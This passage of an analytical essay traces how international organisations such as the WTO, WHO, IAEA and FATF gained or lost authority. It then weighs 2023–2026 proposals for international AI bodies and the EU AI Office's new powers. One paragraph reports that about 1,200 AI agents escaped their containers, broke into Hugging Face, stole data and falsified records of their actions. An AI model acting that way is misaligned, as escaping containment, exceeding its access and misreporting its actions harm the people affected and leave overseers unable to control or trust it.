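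The judges on the WTO's Appellate Body soon had to interpret vague passages of the trade agreements, and American officials came to think the judges were inventing obligations. One long dispute concerned the duties the United States charged on goods that foreign firms sold too cheaply. When calculating these duties, American officials left out the sales that firms made at higher prices, which made the duties larger. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this practice.

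The United States could not change WTO rules without the consent of all the other members. But the WTO also appointed its appeal judges by consensus, for fixed terms, and from 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three judges it needed to hear an appeal, and the last judge left in November 2020. A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and governments have done so more than twenty times. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute in 2020 for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

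Unanimity rules keep common institutions in place, as Pierson argued, but only if those institutions continue by default. When members must periodically renew an institution by consensus, a single dissatisfied member can block its renewal.

### Health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, has an unusual legal power. A simple majority of its members can pass regulations on matters such as quarantine, and these regulations bind every member that does not opt out in time. Members used the power cautiously, and by the 1980s the regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

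In 2003 a new and deadly disease, SARS, spread from southern China, where officials had hidden the early cases. WHO staff tracked the outbreak through press reports and doctors' messages, criticised China in public and advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Toronto and elsewhere. The existing regulations did not provide for any of this. Two years later governments wrote much of it into new regulations. Under these, members must report any event that might become an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO may act on unofficial reports, and its director-general may declare an emergency even if the affected country objects.

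The WHO's advice to governments after it declares an international health emergency is not binding. In early 2020 it advised against travel restrictions over the new coronavirus, and most governments imposed them anyway. In June 2024 members agreed on amendments to the International Health Regulations that created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not opted out. The United States had rejected them that July.

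In May 2025 the members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. Politicians in several countries had warned that it would let the WHO order lockdowns, and governments feared such drift enough to state in the text that nothing in it allows WHO officials to impose lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. They left for later the hard question of how to share dangerous viruses and the vaccines developed from them, and countries could not sign the agreement until they had settled an annex on it.

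The United States, the WHO's largest funder, left on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. The WHO had already cut its planned 2026–27 budget by about a fifth and reduced its staff.

Schmitter's terms fit some of the five histories better than others.

| Body | Scope since its founding | Level since its founding | Nearest term | Main cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
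| ICAO | Wider: security, environment | Higher through audits | Spillover, within technical limits | Large markets acting alone |
| IAEA | Little change | Higher for states that accept the protocol; lost in North Korea and largely lost in Iran | Build-up, with spill-back in the hardest cases | Iraq's secret programme; war and defiance |
| FATF | Wider: terrorism, weapons, cryptocurrency | Higher through lists | Spillover | Terrorist attacks; pressure from rich countries |
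| WTO | Little change | Lower since 2019 | Spill-back | One member's objections to judges |
| WHO | Wider: any serious health threat | Higher since 2005, but advice is not binding | Modest spillover, then one large exit | SARS; distrust after the coronavirus pandemic |

The WTO fits Schmitter's categories awkwardly because it has lost authority but still covers the same subjects, and he had no separate name for that combination.

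### Why staffs expand their missions

The WHO's conduct in 2003 is a good example of a process that the American political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore described. *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* asked whether these organisations do what their creators intend, and the pair's 2004 book, *Rules for the World*, answered at length. The book treats international organisations as bureaucracies whose authority comes partly from their power to make rules. People defer to officials who are experts and seem impartial, which lets officials decide what counts as a problem and which solutions are reasonable. Officials tend to find problems that call for the methods they know, so their missions grow in ways that governments did not plan.

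The IMF began by helping countries with short-term shortages of foreign currency. Its economists traced the shortages to governments' spending and credit policies, so the Fund began attaching conditions to its loans. When programmes failed, the staff concluded that they had to change more of the economy, and the conditions spread to taxes, banks and state companies. Failure later expanded the mission of the euro's institutions in much the same way. The UN refugee agency began in 1951 with a three-year mandate, mainly to help Europeans displaced by earlier events, and its officials gradually persuaded governments to let it work worldwide.

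Haas expected common institutions to seek larger roles, and this account better explains why their officials can sincerely believe they need those roles. It explains less about authority over states. The refugee agency needs a government's permission to work in its country and depends on donations, so its mission grew much faster than its power to compel anyone. The IMF could insist on its conditions because borrowing governments needed money, but rich members that did not borrow could ignore its advice. Staff initiative also explains little of what happened at the FATF, where the secretariat is small and ministries set the agenda.

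### Measuring authority

Five well-known agencies cannot show what usually happens, partly because people choose such examples for their interesting histories. *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores 76 international organisations annually from 1950, or from their founding if later, to 2010. The sample includes ICAO, the IAEA, the WTO and the WHO, but not the FATF.

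They scored each organisation from 0 to 1 on delegation and on pooling, averaging each score across six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the founding treaty, setting the budget, dealing with members that do not pay, and making policy. Delegation is higher when people who do not take instructions from governments set the agenda, share in the final decision or judge disputes. For pooling, a decision that each state makes for itself scores 0, consensus 0.33, a qualified majority 0.66 and a simple majority 1. The researchers multiplied that score by a fraction if the decision was not binding or needed ratification, for instance by 0.5 if a binding rule applied only to the states that ratified it.

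Authority grew among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010. Their average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and their average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35, with most of the increase after 1992. The rise in delegation is equivalent to replacing occasional arbitration between states with a standing court that hears private complaints and can authorise retaliation. Across the whole sample, delegation changed in 49 organisations and increased in 44 of them.

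But Hooghe and colleagues concluded that delegation does not appear to lead to more delegation, because they found almost no association between how much authority an organisation usually delegated and how much that amount changed. Pooling rose in 37 organisations, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 27. Where pooling is high, it was mostly part of the organisation's original design. The bodies that pool most tend to be worldwide and to have a single task, and ICAO has no national veto in any of the six kinds of decision. States may therefore give a technical agency majority voting when they create it, rather than waiting for gradual change.

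The scores stop in 2010, before the collapse of the Appellate Body and the American withdrawals. They also measure formal rules, so the WTO would still be scored as having a court after its judges had left, and a grey list that works through banks would not count.

### Which organisations take on new subjects

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, used the same 76 organisations to ask why some widen their scope. They used the wording of each organisation's founding documents to classify it as general-purpose (32) or task-specific (44). General-purpose organisations, such as the European Union or the Andean Community, have open-ended aims for a group of peoples who feel some connection. Task-specific organisations address a defined problem and admit anyone the problem affects. They then counted how many of 25 policy fields each organisation dealt with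 every year.

General-purpose organisations added an average of 6.2 policy fields between their founding and 2010, or roughly one every five years. Task-specific organisations added about one, or roughly one every 45 years. Hooghe and colleagues attribute the difference to what governments originally agreed to. A government that joins an open-ended community expects it to take up problems nobody has foreseen, while governments with little in common can cooperate on a single task because they know in advance what it involves.

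This is strong evidence against the claim that narrow bodies usually broaden, although counting 25 wide fields misses some kinds of growth. An agency that moves from inspecting declared reactors to searching for secret ones has changed a great deal without entering a new field. The average also allows for exceptions, and the researchers expect a task-specific body to widen if its problem spreads into other areas, which fairly describes the FATF.

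They also found that general-purpose organisations tend to have far fewer members than task-specific ones, which matters even more for a world government. In their latest data, the typical general-purpose organisation had ten members and the typical task-specific one had 110. Members of a broad organisation choose newcomers carefully, usually by unanimity, because each one may end up helping to govern the rest. A de facto world government would need to cover a wide range of subjects and include nearly all states, and few organisations do both. The United Nations does, but its General Assembly can't make binding law for its members, and five countries hold vetoes in its Security Council.

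### How organisations die or stop working

Even slow growth adds up if international bodies last. Pierson's account of sunk costs gives a reason to expect them to, but many have not. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and half lasted less than two decades.

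Many of these deaths were reorganisations. Successors replaced 61 organisations, and another 40 merged or joined a larger body, as the International Bureau of Education joined UNESCO in 1969. Governments dissolved 58, and 48 faded away after ten years without meetings or other activity. Excluding replacements and mergers, 117 organisations, about a fifth of the total, ended without a formal successor. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) found a similar proportion in a sample of 150. By 2014, 36 had died outright, 16 had been replaced, nine had joined other organisations and 89 were still alive.

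War and political upheaval ended many international organisations. Between a quarter and 30 per cent of existing organisations ended in each of the 1930s and 1940s, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. Technical bodies survived best worldwide. Of the 19 that existed when the First World War began, 17 survived it, while neither of the two security organisations did. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that long-term survivors such as the telegraph and postal unions were very useful in practice and had little effect on the balance of power. An AI body would also do technical work, but it would be closer to military power.

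The Danube commission could borrow money and issue binding regulations without its members' direct approval, which gave it more independence than most agencies have now. Its practical value probably helped it survive the First World War, but the great powers around the river changed again, and it ended in 1939.

The same data partly support Schmitter's view that withdrawal is easiest early on. An organisation's chance of surviving falls steeply over its first thirty years and then levels off, so one that reaches fifty is fairly safe. Age may matter less than this suggests, however, because long-lived organisations also tend to have many members. The link between size and survival does not prove that size protects an organisation, since members may join because it is already doing well.

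Debre and Dijkstra tested more explanations against one another, including wars between members, falling national income and competition from other organisations. Only staff size helped to explain outright death. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were less likely to die, while clauses that made a treaty easier to adapt had no effect. This supports Barnett and Finnemore's view that officials can defend their organisation, but governments also hire large staffs for bodies they value and intend to keep. The measure is also rough, because exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the others had failed. *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts 21 major bodies that have died since 1815, a much lower death rate than for minor ones.

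An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations that promote trade between their members, from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as dead if a standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. She called it a zombie if it still met but its members traded less than their size, distance and shared language would predict. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. She argues that organisations do better when they can attract good staff and let them make decisions. The Caribbean Community, for example, struggled to fill senior posts in Georgetown, Guyana, as the city became poorer and more dangerous compared with its neighbours.

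Trade between members is an imperfect test of an organisation's health, since a useful trade body may have members with little to sell one another. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, now distinguishes life, stagnation, change and decline, and warns that stagnation need not mean failure. An idle organisation that continues to meet keeps its legal authority and can adapt when politics changes. This has mixed implications for the drift claim, because encapsulation is common but governments may leave powers in a dormant body that later members can revive.

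### The American withdrawals

Recent US withdrawals have tested this resilience more severely. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the WHO and the Paris climate agreement, and that July his administration gave notice that the United States would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. On 7 January 2026 he ordered the government to leave or stop funding 66 more bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The list included the UN climate convention and the panel of scientists that assesses climate change, but not ICAO, the IAEA or the WTO.

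*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that in earlier departures, an organisation's risk of death rose with the share of members that left. When a region's dominant power left, the organisation tended to survive, and many of these countries returned, often after reforms. The United States fits that pattern at UNESCO, which it left in 1984, rejoined in 2003, left again in 2018 and rejoined in 2023. But the paper's data end in 2014, and no country had left so many bodies at once.

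The United States has often had more effect by staying in an organisation and obstructing it than by leaving. It disabled the WTO's court while remaining a member. In October 2025 the IMO, the shipping agency, was close to adopting a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The charge would have raised an estimated $10 billion or more a year for a new fund, and no government could have withheld the money. The United States had no formal veto, but it threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49.

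## Proposals for international AI bodies, 2023 to 2026

Most proposals for international AI bodies are modelled on the agencies that inspect nuclear reactors, audit airline regulators or blacklist countries with lax banking laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI systems. It would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict the use of models. They wanted it to concentrate on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and to leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

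The proposal is close to Mitrany's method, since it gives the agency one task and the powers to match, and leaves everything else to governments. But the agency's reach could still grow. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needed $100 million of computing when the agency opened would need about $1 million four years later. Far more companies could build one, and the agency would have to inspect them all without any change to its charter. If the threshold for inspection were based on computing power rather than performance, equally capable models would soon fall below it, and the agency would have a good reason to ask for a lower one.

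Ho and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, listed eight jobs that governments might do together and grouped them under four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, as the UN's climate panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help governments apply them, with ICAO, the IAEA and the FATF as precedents. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, much as the Gavi alliance does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power, as the CERN laboratory does for particle physics.

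Ho and colleagues started from functions, as Mitrany did, but they also described what might come later. At first, the governance organisation would only "possibly" check compliance. If cheaper computing put dangerous systems within reach of many more people, governments might have to control inputs such as chips. Ho and colleagues thus anticipated functional spillover. They also suggested, more tentatively, that sharing access to AI could persuade countries to accept oversight, which resembles the package deals Haas saw in Europe. They did not want the organisation to grow without limit, and counted keeping its scope appropriate among its main challenges.

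Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions in *International AI Institutions* (2023). They sorted them into seven models: bodies that build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate national policies, enforce standards or restrictions, respond to emergencies, do joint research, or distribute benefits. They also warned that people who copy agencies founded decades ago may underestimate how far governments now prefer to extend existing rules and bodies. They listed the rules for updating a body's mandate as an open question, so proposals had said much more about an agency's initial functions than about who could change them.

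*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), published by the United Nations University, argued that no existing agency could simply be copied. A few private companies, mostly American, held most of the safety expertise and computing power, which limited what an international regulator could do.

### One agency or many

Before most of these proposals appeared, Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of trade and environmental agreements to ask how much authority over AI a single global body should hold (*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, 2020).

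Proponents of a central body argue mainly that it has more influence. Environmental negotiators left trade measures out of their own treaties for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. The WTO thus influenced environmental policy without taking it on as a task, and counting the subjects an agency formally covers would miss this kind of growth. Without central authority, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to correct this. A central body is also cheaper for small countries, which cannot afford to send experts to dozens of separate meetings.

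Large negotiations, however, are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the trade talks that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. A central body can also be brittle, because lobbyists have only one institution to win over and a failure affects everything at once. If it survives but does little, it can prevent a better arrangement from being created. Its founders may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew.

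Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body matters more than the choice of whether to centralize, and that locking in a bad one could be worse than having many bodies. The WTO, their best example of central power, had lost the quorum of its appeal court two months before they presented the paper, which supports their warning that central bodies can be brittle. Their remedies include regular renegotiation, modular expansion, which lets members add tasks separately, and sunset clauses, which end an arrangement unless members renew it. A sunset clause would be the simplest protection against unwanted growth, but if renewal required consensus, it could leave the whole agency as vulnerable to a single member's veto as the WTO's court was.

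In March 2024 Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the search for a single institution to govern AI had already faded, and that many people now expected several overlapping ones. They thought AI raised too many kinds of problem, involved too many kinds of actor and faced too much geopolitical rivalry for one body to handle. The UN's advisory panel on AI took a similar view. In September 2024 it proposed an exchange for technical standards, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI Office to assist with such initiatives. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, endorsed all of these proposals in remarks published by the UN.

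The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge University, extends the case against a single authority by arguing that countries can coordinate if they agree on functions and their different methods achieve the same results. Its example is ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, which works with Washington on compatible standards and with Beijing on China's governance initiative. ASEAN has no leading AI companies but gains influence by hosting the discussions.

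This is the closest of these arguments to Mitrany's, but unlike his, it doesn't include an agency with the power to carry out the task. Someone still has to judge whether an American test and a Chinese test achieve the same result. In aviation, ICAO's auditors handle this sort of question. For AI, governments would need to agree on a judge, which would soon have considerable authority if its verdicts decided which models a country could import.

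### What governments asked for in 2026

Interest in a single institution revived in 2026, after AI agents had attacked real computer systems. In *Foreign Affairs*, the Oxford researcher Trager (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from their digital containers that spring. They broke into Hugging Face, the largest online library of AI models, stole private information and falsified the records of their actions. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders cited similar incidents in their call that September.

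The call asks for an institution able to "enable verification", which leaves open whether it would have its own inspectors or rely on national ones. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, told Politico that he would personally prefer a new body like the IAEA within the UN, but he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. Anews reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, also compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, but wanted the G7 and G20 involved because he considered them more focused than the UN. The organisers chose not to ask for a pause in AI development. The call's vagueness has helped it gather support, with more than 30 leaders endorsing it by October, but it postpones the questions on which governments are most likely to disagree.

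The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison. That would be faster, but it depends on the American government choosing to prosecute its own leading companies.

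On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He was opening a summit in Barbados where governments would look for common principles and methods and adapt them to their own systems (Mediafax, *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*), without aiming at a treaty or binding rules. A UN official told the summit that rich countries had about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries had six, so most of the poorest governments could not supervise AI alone, whatever principles they adopted. By the close of the summit, Guterres was asking governments "to begin discussions" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He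 leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Other proposals take the FATF as their model. In a May 2026 commentary for Fortune, Shlomit Wagman, who had spent years designing and evaluating FATF standards, argued that finance is a better precedent for AI than arms control. Banks are private, compete across borders and share risks that none can contain alone, and the FATF changed their behaviour without waiting decades for governments to ratify a treaty.

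Trager, one of the researchers who proposed the four bodies in 2023, has turned this idea into a plan. Governments would create a standards body through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, which Trager thinks would take months. Its members would agree on safety standards and write them into national law. The standards might require outside evaluations, forbid companies to develop models that pose serious biological risks, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process. The body would then certify the countries that met the standards and publicly name those that did not.

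The proposed body would not send inspectors into companies. Trager points out that nobody needs to visit California to learn whether American law requires companies to report AI incidents. The body could also collect data from the firms that sell computing power to AI developers. Its members would enforce the standards through trade, by refusing AI products from badly regulated countries and withholding what those countries need to make their own. For example, the Netherlands could refuse to sell them its chip-printing machines, and South Korea could refuse to sell them its memory chips.

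This plan does not require governments to admit foreign inspectors to their leading laboratories, the demand they are most likely to refuse. But reading a country's laws does not show whether its regulators enforce them, so the FATF also sends assessors. The threat of trade restrictions would also be weakest against the United States, the country that matters most. Banks fear the FATF's lists partly because the United States can cut them off from the dollar. To put similar pressure on Washington, Taiwan would have to withhold chipmaking materials from the United States, which it depends on for weapons. Trager expects the United States and China to join anyway, especially if their trading partners do.

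Countries that buy AI could apply some of that pressure without a new agency. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, Brazil, the European Union and others should admit only AI models that have passed agreed tests and audits. President Macron of France suggested something similar at the Barbados summit. If enough large markets set their own conditions, American companies might prefer a single international standard, much as governments in the 1990s preferred ICAO's auditors to American ones.

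Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes proposals for American rules that the heads of leading AI companies published in June and July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted compulsory outside testing of the largest models, with a legal power to block releases like the one the Federal Aviation Administration has over aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. If Congress adopted Amodei's version, the United States could probably meet many of Trager's standards without a foreign body requiring it to.

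### Room to grow

The proposals differ most in what could happen after an agency opens.

| Proposal | Task | Strongest power | Members | How the body could grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Reduce existential risk from the most powerful AI | Inspect projects and restrict deployment | Countries with projects above the threshold | More projects cross the threshold |
| Governance organisation of Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Set standards and help governments apply them | Possibly monitor compliance | Governments, perhaps with companies and others | Monitoring, then control of chips and other inputs |
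| Norwegian and Finnish call, 2026 | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Undecided | UN members | States meet whenever a model crosses a capability threshold |
| Guterres's framework, 2026 | Agree on common principles and tests | Oversight, not yet defined | UN members | Left to negotiation |
| Trager's standards body, 2026 | Set standards and certify countries | Members limit AI trade with countries that fail | Countries that join the declaration | Members tighten standards and add stronger measures |

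OpenAI's 2023 proposal and Guterres's framework are closest to functionalism as Mitrany meant it. OpenAI's agency would have strong powers, but only over one danger. Guterres's framework covers more subjects but would leave each government to apply the principles, so there would be little common authority to extend. Mitrany's rule for adding tasks, under which governments decided in council, would be enough for both.

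Trager's body relies much more on growth. Trager presents it as a foundation for further measures and wants its members to revise standards as quickly as the FATF did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Founding it by declaration would make this easier, because parliaments would not have to ratify its original remit or later additions. The new measures would mostly increase the body's authority over AI and might never extend it to another field. On-site visits would be an obvious early addition, since certificates based on laws alone would lose credibility after the first serious accident in a certified country. Each member would still have to pass its own laws and impose its own trade restrictions, so a government could refuse a new standard and accept the consequences.

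The Norwegian and Finnish call would give states regular occasions to extend integration without specifying in advance what to add. States would meet just after a new model was found to have a dangerous capability, and they could hardly avoid discussing whether the existing rules were enough. These would be crises of the kind Schmitter described, which often end in encapsulation. If governments could not agree, they would have no stronger arrangement to fall back on.

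An agency with strong powers from the start would not need to grow much, but it is very hard to found because governments can see what they are giving up. The body Trager proposes is easier to found because governments give up less at first, but it would have to grow stronger to control the most dangerous systems. People who want effective oversight and people who fear creeping authority may therefore both focus on the clauses on who can tighten a standard and how a member can leave.

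### Whether governments want any of this

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that most of these designs solve the wrong problem. They are meant to suit everyone's interests, but Leicht thinks the major powers have too little interest in any arrangement made before a crisis. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it needs little from other countries. If smaller powers take the lead, Washington and Beijing may suspect them of trying to catch up. Checking an AI agreement might also mean giving outsiders access to closely guarded models and training processes. Successful agreements on civil technology have not involved military secrets in this way, so Leicht thinks an AI agreement would be closer to a disarmament treaty.

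Leicht also thinks AI changes too quickly for slow negotiations. Officials first negotiated the EU's AI Act as a technical law about consumer products. As AI became more important, ministers and heads of government took over, reopened compromises that their advisers had reached for other reasons, and nearly abandoned the law. This is a serious problem for functionalism, which depends on specialists keeping control of a task long enough to get something done.

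Some of Leicht's argument, written before the incidents of 2026, now looks dated. Leicht thought smaller powers cared too little about AI to lead, but more than 30 leaders have since backed an international institution. In July 2026 over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Leicht's argument about the great powers has held up better. The United States and China did not sign the September call, and *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, still describes a lack of trust between them as the main obstacle. The United States would not accept limits if it could not confirm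 that China was keeping them, and China would have little reason to stop while American companies were ahead.

Leicht expects governments to cooperate only after something goes badly wrong, and then only on narrow problems such as an AI-designed pathogen or dangerous models in the hands of terrorists. Leicht's best example is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which addressed one risk from one country and won the support of China and Russia, although it did not last. Leicht therefore advises experts to prepare small, separable measures that leaders could adopt in a crisis meeting. Such deals would be very different from a planned world authority, but Leicht adds that many temporary treaties have prepared the way for broader institutions.

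## What the first AI bodies have gained and lost, 2023 to 2026

Governments have set up many public AI bodies since 2023, but only one supranational body, the European AI Office, has clearly gained authority since it opened. The Office supervises the most capable AI models sold in the European Union and received new powers on 2 August 2026. The new AI bodies outside the Union still cannot compel a government or a company to do anything.

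### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission founded the AI Office by its own decision, *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision took effect on 21 February, three months before the Council gave final approval to the AI Act, which the Office was to enforce. The Parliament and the governments had already agreed on the Act's contents in December 2023, so the Commission was preparing for their decision rather than forcing it. The Office belongs to the Commission's department for communications networks and technology, follows that department's annual plan and drew its first officials from the department's existing staff. It has none of the independence of the European Central Bank.

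The Office's first tasks concerned general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work and which other companies build into their products. It had to develop tests for these models, watch for unforeseen risks and investigate suspected breaches of the rules. The Commission promised that the Office would not affect national authorities' powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

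The AI Act gave the Commission sole charge of general-purpose models. Since August 2025 their makers have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations normally have further duties, including testing for safety and reporting serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by testing models itself, ordering a company to restrict or withdraw one, and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most of the leading companies are American, so the Commission has authority over firms whose government has no vote on the rules.

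The Commission can also change the computing threshold. A change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and no single government can block it. This power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either body objects, although either can revoke it at any time. A government that wants to end the power needs allies, whereas the United States could empty the WTO's appeal court on its own by withholding its consent.

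### What changed on 2 August 2026

The AI Act of 2024 left the Office supervising models and national authorities supervising most of the systems built on them. Many companies make both, and the Act allowed the Office to supervise a system whose maker had also built the model, but it did not make that power exclusive. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal of 19 November to simplify the Act, the European Commission asked for exclusive power to supervise such systems and AI inside the largest online platforms. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) dates the provisional deal between the Parliament and the governments to 7 May 2026, the Parliament's vote to 16 June and the Council's adoption to 29 June. The new supervisory powers applied from 2 August.

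The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the AI Office sole power to enforce the AI Act against two groups of systems. The first is systems whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, also built the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union), whoever built the model. An employer that only uses one of these systems still answers to its national authority.

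Governments kept several fields for national authorities even where one company built both the model and the system. These are products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices; critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply; systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide; and systems for the administration of justice.

The Office now has most of the powers of a competition authority in its own field. It can order a company to hand over information and give access to its systems. Its officials can enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help, calling in the police where appropriate. Some countries require a judge's permission for the search. The judge may check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive,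 but may not question whether it is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision is lawful.

The Office can also make a company's promises binding, take a system off the market and impose fines. It can add penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply, and bill the company for the cost of enforcement. The IAEA has no comparable powers, since its inspectors need the consent of the government they are inspecting.

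The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) presents the change as stronger, centralised enforcement, while *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, stresses that the Office "will no longer be responsible" for the excepted fields. Both descriptions are accurate. The Office lost the claim it had held since 2024 over products, infrastructure and courts, but it gained authority over platforms and no longer shares authority over what it kept.

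### More authority over fewer duties

The same law postponed most of what the Office would have enforced. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their makers were to manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight from 2 August 2026, but now have until 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, the deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

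Parliament and the governments also softened other rules. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. AI in machinery is now covered mostly by the law on machines instead of the Act. The Commission may waive particular duties where another EU law already gives equal protection. However, legislators also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and those that make child sexual abuse material, with both bans applying from 2 December 2026.

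Until the end of 2027, the Office can search a company's premises but will mostly have bans and labelling rules to enforce against AI systems. In Schmitter's terms this comes closest to build-up, because the Office still deals only with AI but has more authority over it. The match is imperfect because formal powers clearly increased in 2026 while regulators asked less of companies that sell recruitment software.

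### Which kind of spillover was it?

Officials cannot judge a chatbot properly without understanding the model behind it, and the Office already tested models. Slides that the Council of the EU circulated on the proposal present the problem to solve as the split between national oversight of systems and European oversight of models. Other Council slides add that companies were building more and more systems on general-purpose models, and that the Office already had the expertise to supervise them. This is a simple form of functional spillover, in which one task builds the skills that make the next task easier to centralise.

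The Commission also supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess and reduce the risks they create. In its *Digital package* questions and answers, the Commission argued that taking over supervision of their AI would let it set the same priorities under that law and the AI Act.

But technical links do not explain how legislators divided supervision. If one company builds both a model and a system that uses it to help run a power grid, an inspector faces the same difficulty as with a chatbot, and the grid is more important. National governments still kept supervision of grid systems. Hoffmann would have expected this, since police, borders and essential supplies are close to what he meant by high politics.

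There is much less evidence of political spillover. Haas would have looked for companies asking for a stronger central authority. The Commission received 718 replies to its consultations in the spring of 2025, 513 to a further call in the autumn and 106 from a panel of smaller firms. It reported that respondents mostly wanted simpler rules and lower compliance costs. The Commission argued on the companies' behalf that one supervisor is simpler than 27, but wanting less paperwork is not the same as wanting a more powerful AI Office. Companies may later develop an interest in the Office's success. The Office is now allowed to run a "regulatory sandbox", in which developers try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, with priority for small firms. The Commission hopes to open it in 2028.

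The Commission's interest is easier to see. It drafted a law that enlarged its own Office and would have let it define the Office's enforcement powers, including fines, in a later rule of its own. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and carried out no impact assessment, on the ground that there were no policy options worth comparing. But it could have compared moving enforcement to Brussels with leaving it to national authorities. Burley and Mattli had described how legal language similarly helped the European Court present political choices as technical ones.

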